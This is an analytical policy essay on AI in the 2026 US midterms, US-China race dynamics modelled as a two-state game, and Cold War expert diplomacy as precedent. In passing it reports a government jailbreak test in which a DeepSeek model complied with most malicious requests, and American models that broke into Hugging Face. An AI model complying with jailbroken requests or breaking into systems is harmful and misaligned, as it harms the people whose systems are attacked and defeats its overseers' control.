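Both networks held back after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance watchdogs told him this may mean the networks had realized that AI money could hurt a candidate. Spending on safe seats also raises a committee's win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency committee, which boasted of backing winners in about 92 percent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

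In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election.

### Whether AI positions changed votes

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and several of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat, and Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Talarico wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state $3.3 billion, and Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on building data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

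*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports a Newsweek analysis which found that the members of Congress who had most strongly supported faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. This is weak evidence that the issue affected their results, because most of those members were probably Republicans, and Republicans lost across the country that year. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's five-point scale of support for data centres, while Democrats averaged 1.97. The analysis would therefore have found the same pattern even if no voter had thought about data centres. A fairer test would compare Republicans who held different positions on data centres in similar districts.

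Election results for candidates backed by AI money also suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Most of the Republicans among them lost, whether their backing came from the network that wanted light regulation or the one that wanted safeguards. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, the two groups should have had different results. However, the networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, so few voters had the chance to judge their positions on it (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

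About 4 in 10 midterm voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Most also seemed exhausted by Trump. Party loyalty limited how much any single issue could sway votes, as 98 percent of Democrats and 93 percent of Republicans voted for their own party in the House elections (ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election*, 2026).

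These polls may understate the effect of data centres, because someone who blamed a data centre for her electricity bill might well have answered "the economy". Data centres probably helped some Democrats in places where people were already angry about them, while AI safety probably decided few races or none.

Politicians may still act as though AI had decided the election. A member of Congress who reads that supporters of data centres lost their seats has good reason not to support data centres, even if the analysis is flawed. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, was already predicting that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

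### Whether the pressure reaches China policy

This pressure has so far concerned buildings, bills, jobs and children much more than relations with China. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence, and a ban would greatly affect competition with China. But Curi reports that El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and affordability when he called it the most important issue of the election.

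Voters who only want cheaper electricity could still affect the contest with China without meaning to. Companies need data centres to train and run frontier models, so if enough towns turn them away, American development will slow down or move abroad. Local opposition could therefore cause a slowdown that Amodei and his fellow executives could not persuade Trump to pursue.

Trump and his advisers have mainly treated public unease about AI as a handicap in competing with China. Trump's warning about state laws presented rules that most voters want as helping Beijing. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks argued that American pessimism about AI could cause the country to lose the race. Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media in April that opposing all regulation would soon be "politically untenable", but also that Washington's willingness to regulate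 or hold back models depended on China being several months behind. On this view, public pressure can lead to regulation only while the United States keeps its lead.

The September agreements with Beijing were probably not an attempt to win over worried voters, even though they came weeks before an election and Trump's handling of AI was unpopular. In early October, he publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The election also gives Democrats more power over domestic rules than over diplomacy. From January 2027 they can hold hearings and write budgets, but the president still decides whether to negotiate with Xi.

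### The nuclear freeze and Ronald Reagan

In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze campaign, an American protest movement, directly targeted policy towards a rival, the Soviet Union. It asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That year, voters approved freeze measures in all but one of the states that voted on them. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate then rejected it.

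President Ronald Reagan never accepted a freeze. He argued that it would lock in a Soviet advantage, and he continued a large military build-up. But his approach to Moscow changed in stages:

- In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and that June his government opened talks on cutting long-range weapons.
- In January 1984, less than a year after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war.
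- In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit. The first change came as the campaign was growing fast. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. But in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Polls had found large majorities in favor of the freeze, so many of its supporters must have voted on other issues. Reagan's softer tone may also have reassured some of them by then.

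Others emphasise Reagan's own beliefs. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces his dislike of nuclear weapons to long before the freeze movement. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates the main change to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She points to a series of shocks the previous autumn, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack.

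Another of those shocks was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which about 100 million Americans watched on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as proof that a film can make an issue more salient, though early polls found that it had changed few viewers' opinions on policy. Reagan had seen it almost six weeks earlier, on 10 October, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". The film's effect on him could not have come through public opinion, because the public had not yet seen it.

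Gorbachev is the best explanation for the treaty itself. Reagan had proposed abolishing medium-range missiles in 1981, but Moscow refused until Gorbachev accepted the idea and intrusive inspections. The protesters probably pushed Reagan to talk sooner and more gently, and his own fear of nuclear war made him willing to bargain, but an agreement still required a willing Soviet partner. The freeze movement also had the advantage of asking for a specific deal with the rival, whereas a president could satisfy every voter who opposed a data centre in 2026 without negotiating with Beijing.

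### Public feeling in China

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they and local officials have reason to fear unrest. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 county governments. Officials were more likely to answer when the request included a threat to organise a protest or complain to their superiors. National policy can also shift after protests. Beijing dropped most of its strict COVID controls in December 2022, days after demonstrations in several cities, although the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, which may also have influenced the decision.

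Nationalist feeling can affect foreign policy too. Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that the Chinese government sometimes allows anti-foreign protests to show other governments that it cannot easily back down, and suppresses them when it wants to compromise. Chinese negotiators could use public anger over American chip controls in the same way.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether public opinion has affected China's AI strategy. The government monitors online opinion but keeps most of its findings private, and censors remove posts that might lead to protests. Officials may also act before anyone protests, so a rule that protects workers from automation could be a response to workers' anger, an attempt to prevent it, or a policy the leadership wanted anyway. Any effect is more likely to appear in policy on jobs and children than in decisions about superintelligence,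 because surveys have found that most Chinese people are optimistic about AI, and few have been pressing the government to slow it down.

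## How beliefs about risk and about the rival turn into racing or restraint

A government deciding whether to slow AI development has to judge how dangerous AI is and what its rival will do. Two governments that consider AI very dangerous may still race if each expects the other to.

### The race argument

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that America could not pause because the Chinese would not. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quoted him as saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Seth (2026) had already reported this view in June, in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

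The strongest version of the race argument starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. Its other premises are that superintelligence would give whoever controls it lasting power over everyone else, that China will build it if it can, and that nobody could tell whether China had secretly broken a promise to stop. If these premises are true, an American pause would not prevent a catastrophe, because a Chinese laboratory could cause the same one a little later. If no catastrophe came, China would hold that lasting power. By this reasoning, an official who is terrified of AI should race just as hard as one who is not.

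Some evidence suggests that China would carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes an American Enterprise Institute commentary that pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that after Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reaction probably reflected tensions with Washington, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

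Bessent's remark also conflates two claims, that China would not pause while the United States races and that China would not pause even if the United States did too. The first could be true even if the second is false. The race argument is a good reason to reject a one-sided pause, but Amodei was not proposing one. To rule out a joint slowdown, Bessent would have to show that China would refuse it or cheat.

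A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson took the argument further, opposing any moratorium because of China and adding that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Self-regulation doesn't follow from opposing a moratorium, since a government can refuse a moratorium and still require safety tests.

### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

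On 14 May 2026, the day after Trump's visit to China began, Anthropic published a more detailed case for staying ahead. Its paper, *2028* (2026), estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of China's and argues that Washington could extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against distillation attacks, in which a developer uses fraudulent accounts to collect a rival model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. One study the paper cites estimates that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

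The case is partly about power. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI to automate repression, and points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

The rest of the argument is about safety. When two countries are closely matched in AI, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic also expects talks with China to go better if the United States is far ahead, and doubts that Chinese laboratories are careful enough to be trusted with the lead. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek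 model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Bessent wants to win, while Anthropic wants a lead partly so that American companies have time to be careful. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line. But Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quoted an earlier essay in which Amodei admitted that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

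### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, because export controls weaken its Chinese competitors and rules against distillation protect its products. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company was pressing for tighter controls again in July. Other American developers can use the race argument to resist regulation, and Trump has used it against people who want to restrict data centres.

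Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

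None of this refutes the argument, which depends on whether the facts behind it are true. The companies' interests are a good reason to check the facts they are best placed to distort, such as how far ahead they are. Chipmakers have a financial interest on the other side, since they would earn more if Washington let them sell freely to China.

### A model with two states

A simple model shows when the argument for racing holds. Two states each choose to race or show restraint, and each outcome has a payoff, a number for how much a state wants it. The numbers here are invented. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets 0, while each state gets 6 if both show restraint and 5 if both race.

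A catastrophe gives both states −20 instead. Each state believes that its probability is *p* if both race, half of *p* if only one does, and zero if neither does. The average payoffs are then:

- racing alone: (1 − *p*/2) × 10 + (*p*/2) × (−20) = 10 − 15*p*
- being left behind: (1 − *p*/2) × 0 + (*p*/2) × (−20) = −10*p*
- mutual racing: (1 − *p*) × 5 + *p* × (−20) = 5 − 25*p*
- mutual restraint: 6

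If the other state restrains itself, racing is better when 10 − 15*p* > 6, so when *p* is below 4/15 (about 0.27). If the other state races, racing is better when 5 − 25*p* > −10*p*, so when *p* is below 1/3 (about 0.33).

| Perceived risk *p* | If the other state restrains itself | If the other state races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Race 8.5, restrain 6 | Race 2.5, restrain −1 | Always race |
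| 0.30 | Race 5.5, restrain 6 | Race −2.5, restrain −3 | Do what the other does |
| 0.40 | Race 4, restrain 6 | Race −5, restrain −4 | Always restrain |

When *p* is below 0.27, both states race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.10, each gets a payoff of 2.5, when mutual restraint would give each 6. Bessent's reasoning is sound in this range, and telling either government that the race is bad for both would not help, because both already know.

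When *p* is between 0.27 and 0.33, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. At *p* = 0.30, a state scores half a point more by restraining itself than by racing if the other state restrains itself, and half a point less if the other races. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the other state is more than 50 percent likely to restrain itself. If both governments put that chance at 40 percent, both will race and get −2.5, although neither wanted to.

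In general, restraint is the better choice when this chance exceeds 5 − 15*p*, so the more a government fears AI, the less it needs to trust its rival. The evidence that Beijing puts deployment ahead of superintelligence should change what Washington does only in this middle range.

Above 0.33, restraint is better even against a rival that races.

### What other payoffs would change

The middle range is narrow only because of the numbers chosen. If we take literally Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, being left behind is as bad as the catastrophe, so its payoff is also −20. Racing against a racing rival is then better at any *p* below 1. Mutual restraint is still stable when *p* is above 0.27, because a state whose rival also holds back is not left behind, but each government has to trust the other far more. At *p* = 0.30, a government would have to be more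 than 97 percent sure that the other was holding back. Reliable inspections might provide that confidence.

A worse catastrophe has the opposite effect. If its payoff is −200 instead of −20, racing is always better only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 4 percent, and restraint is always better when it is above about 5 percent. Typical estimates of that chance in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey were about this low. People who agree on such odds can therefore still disagree about racing if they differ on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing to China.

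The three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe correspond to different values in this model. Believers in the dominance doctrine set *p* low. They consider second place disastrous because they expect even a lead of a few months to keep growing as AI speeds up its own development. Believers in the extinction doctrine set *p* very high. Under the replacement doctrine, second place is not much worse than first, so there is less reason to race.

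### When only one government is afraid

Suppose one government puts *p* at 0.4 and the other puts it at 0.1. Each has one choice that is better whatever the other does, so neither has to guess its rival's choice. The less worried state races and expects a payoff of 8.5. The more worried state restrains itself and expects −4, because it gives up the prize and, by its own estimate, still faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

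Briefings that alarm the worried government further would change nothing, because it is already holding back. It can't credibly threaten to race in reply, because racing would leave it worse off, with a payoff of −5. It could try to persuade the other government, whose estimate of the risk would have to rise from 0.1 to above 0.27. The estimate would not need to reach 0.33, because the unworried state can count on the worried one to restrain itself. Evidence from the unworried state's own laboratories would probably persuade it more than a rival's warnings would.

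The worried state could also offer a bargain. The unworried state gets only 2.5 points more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, while the worried state would gain 10 points from a joint slowdown. A trade concession could give the unworried state more than 2.5 points while taking less than 10 from the worried state. A penalty would also work if it reduced the value of racing by more than 2.5 points. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, favours something like this, arguing that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

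### The moratorium model of May 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a more elaborate model to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. A leader and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. Winning is safe for a state that paused, but a state that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

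A state's expected payoff is P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*], where *s* is the state's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, and *r* is the rival's chance of avoiding catastrophe if the rival wins. The value of *s* is either 1 or 0.85. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ (sigma), with a higher σ making the result less predictable. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

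The paper's formulas give the cost of catastrophe at which a state would pause:

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, once *C* reaches | Pauses even if its rival races, once *C* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same, with σ = 0.1 but the loser keeping 30 percent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning at equal speed, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.4 |
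| The laggard facing that leader | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states have the same three zones as in the simple model. They race if *C* is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9, and between those values their choice depends on trust. The catastrophe in the simple model has a *C* of 2 on this scale, which would put equal states in the middle zone. In the simple model, however, they race at a 15 percent risk, partly because that model assumes one racer is only half as dangerous as two. In the moratorium model, a lone racer creates a 12 percent risk, almost as much as both together.

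A gap in capability creates a fourth zone, which the paper calls "Subversion". If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader in the table pauses, because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. So one state can race while the other pauses, even if both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

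In the model, a "moratorium" means developing superintelligence slowly and without risk, because one state always wins even if both pause. This is quite different from the moratorium campaigners want, and a ban under which nobody built superintelligence would have different payoffs. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas σ only affects who wins. The model also has only two players, who choose once and both know how bad a catastrophe would really be. It therefore can't represent a worried government facing an unworried one, as the paper acknowledges.

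The model also doesn't show that a moratorium is close. The paper cites President Biden's safety order and the new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but it doesn't mention that Trump reversed course on both. Two of the seven researchers behind it work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to examine closely how they chose this evidence.

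### The three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing in an October 2026 paper that uses no formal model. They warn first that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win. They also warn that a race could lead to war. A race would speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which might tempt a weaker state to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

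Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A crisis could begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The third danger is loss of control. Racing takes time and researchers away from safety work, and it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and cooperation harder. The paper quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the simple model, this is Bessent's belief that second place is as bad as catastrophe.

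Both models omit war, and including it would make mutual racing less attractive. But Rendall and colleagues never weigh their three dangers against the danger of holding back. Being overtaken is a risk of racing, but it is also Bessent's main reason for racing, and they don't estimate whether a more cautious America would be overtaken sooner. Their advice to avoid provoking Beijing also depends heavily on their view that China is not yet racing for superintelligence. If they are wrong, avoiding provocation would achieve less and have greater downsides.

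One proposal that even racing states could accept is to share safety research. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. Similarly, no state gains if its rival loses control of an AI system.

In the simple model, if research lowered *p* from 0.35 to 0.20, two states that had been restraining themselves would start to race and accept a 20 percent risk. But if two states are already racing, sharing the research makes both safer. The United States and China are closer to that second situation.

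### The belief that a lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the leader could use part of its lead to make AI safe, then negotiate from a position of strength. Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months rests on a similar idea. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

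Rendall and colleagues object that America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either get China to accept American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in Washington.

The more immediate doubt is whether the leading country would ever slow down and let its lead shrink. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The June controls on Anthropic kept leading American models off the market, which the administration might not have risked if China had been level. But Trump had called off the May signing to protect the same lead, and a president who treats any narrowing of the lead as a defeat can't use it to gain time.

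Axios reported in September that American companies are also racing each other. A two-year lead over China would not help a company compete with its closest competitor if that competitor is in the same city.

Fear of AI can also become a reason to race if a government believes it would be a more careful leader than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own laboratories, racing alone, would run only a fifth of the risk *p*, while the rival's would run all of it. In the simple model, racing is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, for any *p* below about 0.67, rather than 0.27. If both governments believe they are the careful one, both will race at levels of risk that would otherwise have deterred them.

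Anthropic's figures suggest that Chinese laboratories are less careful about misuse, but the figures provide little evidence about loss of control, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were American.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead is a reason to slow down now. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the work, computing power increasingly provides extra researchers and workers, so America could slow down and still recover. If this ability to recover raises the American payoff for being left behind from 0 to 4 in the simple model, restraint is better against a racing China once *p* passes about 0.08.

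Parrack also considers how this could go wrong. China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Beijing has already rejected one plan that would preserve the American lead. In a September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Chinese officials called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts told Qi that both the Americans who wanted to slow AI development and those who did not were trying to contain China.

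Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint on American terms were worth 3 to China instead of 6, China would be tempted to race alone until *p* passed 0.47. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's claim that a large lead helps negotiations, because although China has more reason to want a deal when it is far behind, it has less reason to keep one that holds it there.

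### Inspectors, companies and third states

Inspections could make restraint stable even between governments that are not very afraid of AI. Suppose two states agree to hold back at *p* = 0.10, where each would normally race. A state that cheats gets 8.5 if nobody notices. If inspectors catch it early enough for the other state to start racing too, it gets 2.5. Holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of getting caught passes about 42 percent. This works only if the other state would race in response, and a government with *p* at 0.4 would not.

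But nobody yet knows how to carry out such inspections reliably. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent, and it is unclear what is technically possible. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favoured a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent promoted the incident channel in November. That channel needs much less trust than a deal on limits, because two states can warn each other of accidents while they race.

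Inspectors might also reveal too much. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* builds on, knowing a lot about a rival's progress can make catastrophe more likely. A state that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. It might therefore be safer for inspectors to report whether a state is keeping its promise without revealing how advanced its models are.

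Companies complicate the model because a government that wants restraint still has to impose it on them. A company keeps much of the profit from winning but would share the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else, so it may keep racing at a level of risk that would make its government stop. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, "we still face almost as much risk". In the simple model, if a lone racer is as dangerous as two, restraint is never the better choice against a rival that races. The same reasoning applies to two companies in San Francisco, except that their government could make both slow down.

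Third states could undermine a bargain between Washington and Beijing by continuing to develop advanced AI after both had stopped. Mutual restraint would then no longer bring the risk to zero, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects are likely to have the computing power to build a frontier model now, but a long slowdown by the two leaders would give them time to obtain methods that need less computing power.

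## What expert contacts between rival states pass on to governments

A government that would hold back if its rival did needs some way to learn what the rival fears. Diplomats are a poor source, because each side treats the other's official statements as bargaining. Unofficial dialogue, also called Track II, brings together experts or former officials who do not negotiate for their governments and can speak more freely. For such talks to affect policy, four things have to happen:

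1. Experts from both countries meet. This takes money, visas and the consent of governments that may be quarrelling.
2. They agree on a description of a danger, for which they need a common vocabulary and enough trust to discuss their own side's weaknesses.
3. They take the description home to people who will listen. Niels Bohr got as far as Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and they had him investigated.
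4. An official finds a use for it, most likely when a decision is pending and the advice helps with something the official already wants.

People who agree on a danger can also disagree about what to do about it. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, separates learning the facts about nuclear weapons from drawing conclusions about policy. Two generals may agree on how many people a nuclear bomb would kill, but one may want to abolish nuclear weapons while the other wants more of them. Knopf argues that cooperation becomes more likely when influential people in both countries also share some policy conclusions.

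### Pugwash and the 1972 treaty on missile defence

In 1957 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They had almost no other way to talk about them across the Cold War divide, and the Pugwash Conferences became a regular event. Von Hippel (1989) reports in *Arms Control Physics* that by 1964 American scientists were urging senior Soviet colleagues to support a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles.

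Missile defences sound harmless, so the Americans had to explain why they were dangerous. If Moscow could shoot down 200 missiles, Washington's cheapest answer would be to build 200 more. An imperfect defence would also work best against the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked, so in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced this reasoning to a community of American arms-control experts, who worked from theory because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. He argued that their ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which allowed each country two limited ABM systems and banned a nationwide missile defense. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista studied the Soviet side and argued that scientists who attended Pugwash helped persuade their leaders.

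The strongest evidence is that the contacts changed the scientists' own minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Rani re-examined Evangelista's case in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* and accepts that the talks probably persuaded the delegation head, though this rests on reports from two American scientists.

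It is much harder to establish what the Soviet scientists then told their leaders. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but hardly any record of their advice survives. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against ABMs directly to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument. Soviet scientists may have persuaded Kosygin where McNamara failed, because Kosygin had less reason to suspect them of a trick. But a good deal else changed before the ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, and those changes could also explain why the Soviet position shifted.

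By then the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a treaty would no longer keep it behind. The United States had also started building an ABM system, which Moscow could hope to limit only by accepting limits itself. Rani adds that Soviet leaders may have concluded that ABMs would not work. If so, they gave up very little for an agreement they wanted anyway. She considers this about as likely as Evangelista's explanation.

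Strategic parity explains why Moscow was ready for some treaty, but it explains less well why Moscow accepted such tight limits on defences. Cost is another possible explanation, but it overlaps with what the Americans had been telling Soviet scientists. A national shield would have been enormously expensive, but it was a bad investment mainly because, as the Americans argued, an enemy could overwhelm it cheaply. Not everyone had to accept this theory to support the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage all at once.

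Rani calls Pugwash a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, but she estimates only about an even chance that the scientists made the difference.

Governments could also tolerate the scientists' message, because a leader like Brezhnev could follow it and keep his missiles. In *Reflections 1957-2003*, Adams recalled that Pugwash participants were not really peace activists, and that arms control did not repudiate nuclear weapons but was "a way of making them more acceptable".

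### Nuclear winter

In 1983 American scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and chill much of the world for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they were right, a country that destroyed its enemy in a first strike might starve even if the enemy never fired back.

Soviet scientists confirmed the result within months, but their work was not fully independent. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet researcher on the subject, had used an American supercomputer during scientific exchanges and taken American climate models home. One simulation that took 40 hours on a Moscow computer would have taken about eight minutes on the American one. In *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment since released, the CIA judged that Soviet research relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and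 models.

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who promoted the nuclear winter research, said he had personally briefed the Soviet foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the General Staff on its findings. He was well placed to do so because he already sat on working groups organised by the Politburo, as a colleague recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. The CIA still expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy. It admitted that it did not know what the leaders privately thought, and suggested watching for much larger civil-defence food stocks, since a government that feared nuclear winter would have to feed people for about a year.

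American officials were no more willing to change course. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes a 1985 Defense Department report which concluded that the findings only strengthened the existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. The department also complained that the Soviets tended to "mirror back to us our own technical analysis" and use it for propaganda. The complaint was partly fair, since according to the CIA, Soviet scientists admitted in private that their results were uncertain but kept to the party line in public.

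Both countries' leaders later spoke as though the idea of nuclear winter had impressed them. In February 1985 Ronald Reagan recalled a nineteenth-century eruption that had brought snow in July, and asked, "if one volcano can do that, what are we talking about" with a nuclear war? In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) cites both remarks as evidence that the theory helped end the arms race.

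Robock and colleagues are nuclear winter researchers who say they are proud of that role, and the quotations do not support so strong a claim. Reagan had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could never be won. Gorbachev was recalling events from some 15 years earlier, and neither man linked the theory to a particular decision about weapons. The theory probably reinforced a fear that both already had.

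Andrei Sakharov's advice in 1987 is more likely to have changed a decision. Gorbachev was refusing to cut missiles unless Reagan limited his planned missile defences. Sakharov, a physicist whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued in public that those defences would never be militarily significant, so Gorbachev could go ahead with the cuts. Unlike the nuclear winter researchers, he was telling a leader how to get something he wanted. The Soviet leadership endorsed Sakharov's view two weeks later, Physics Today reports. However, Sakharov was not the only person making this argument, and Gorbachev may already have been looking for a reason to drop his condition.

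### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running expert dialogue of this kind on AI began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started discussing AI and national security. Private foundations pay for it. Participants described their methods at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, who had run the Pentagon's policy office under President Biden, led the American team. The Chinese team includes security scholars such as Xiao Qian and draws on more than 20 experts in China.

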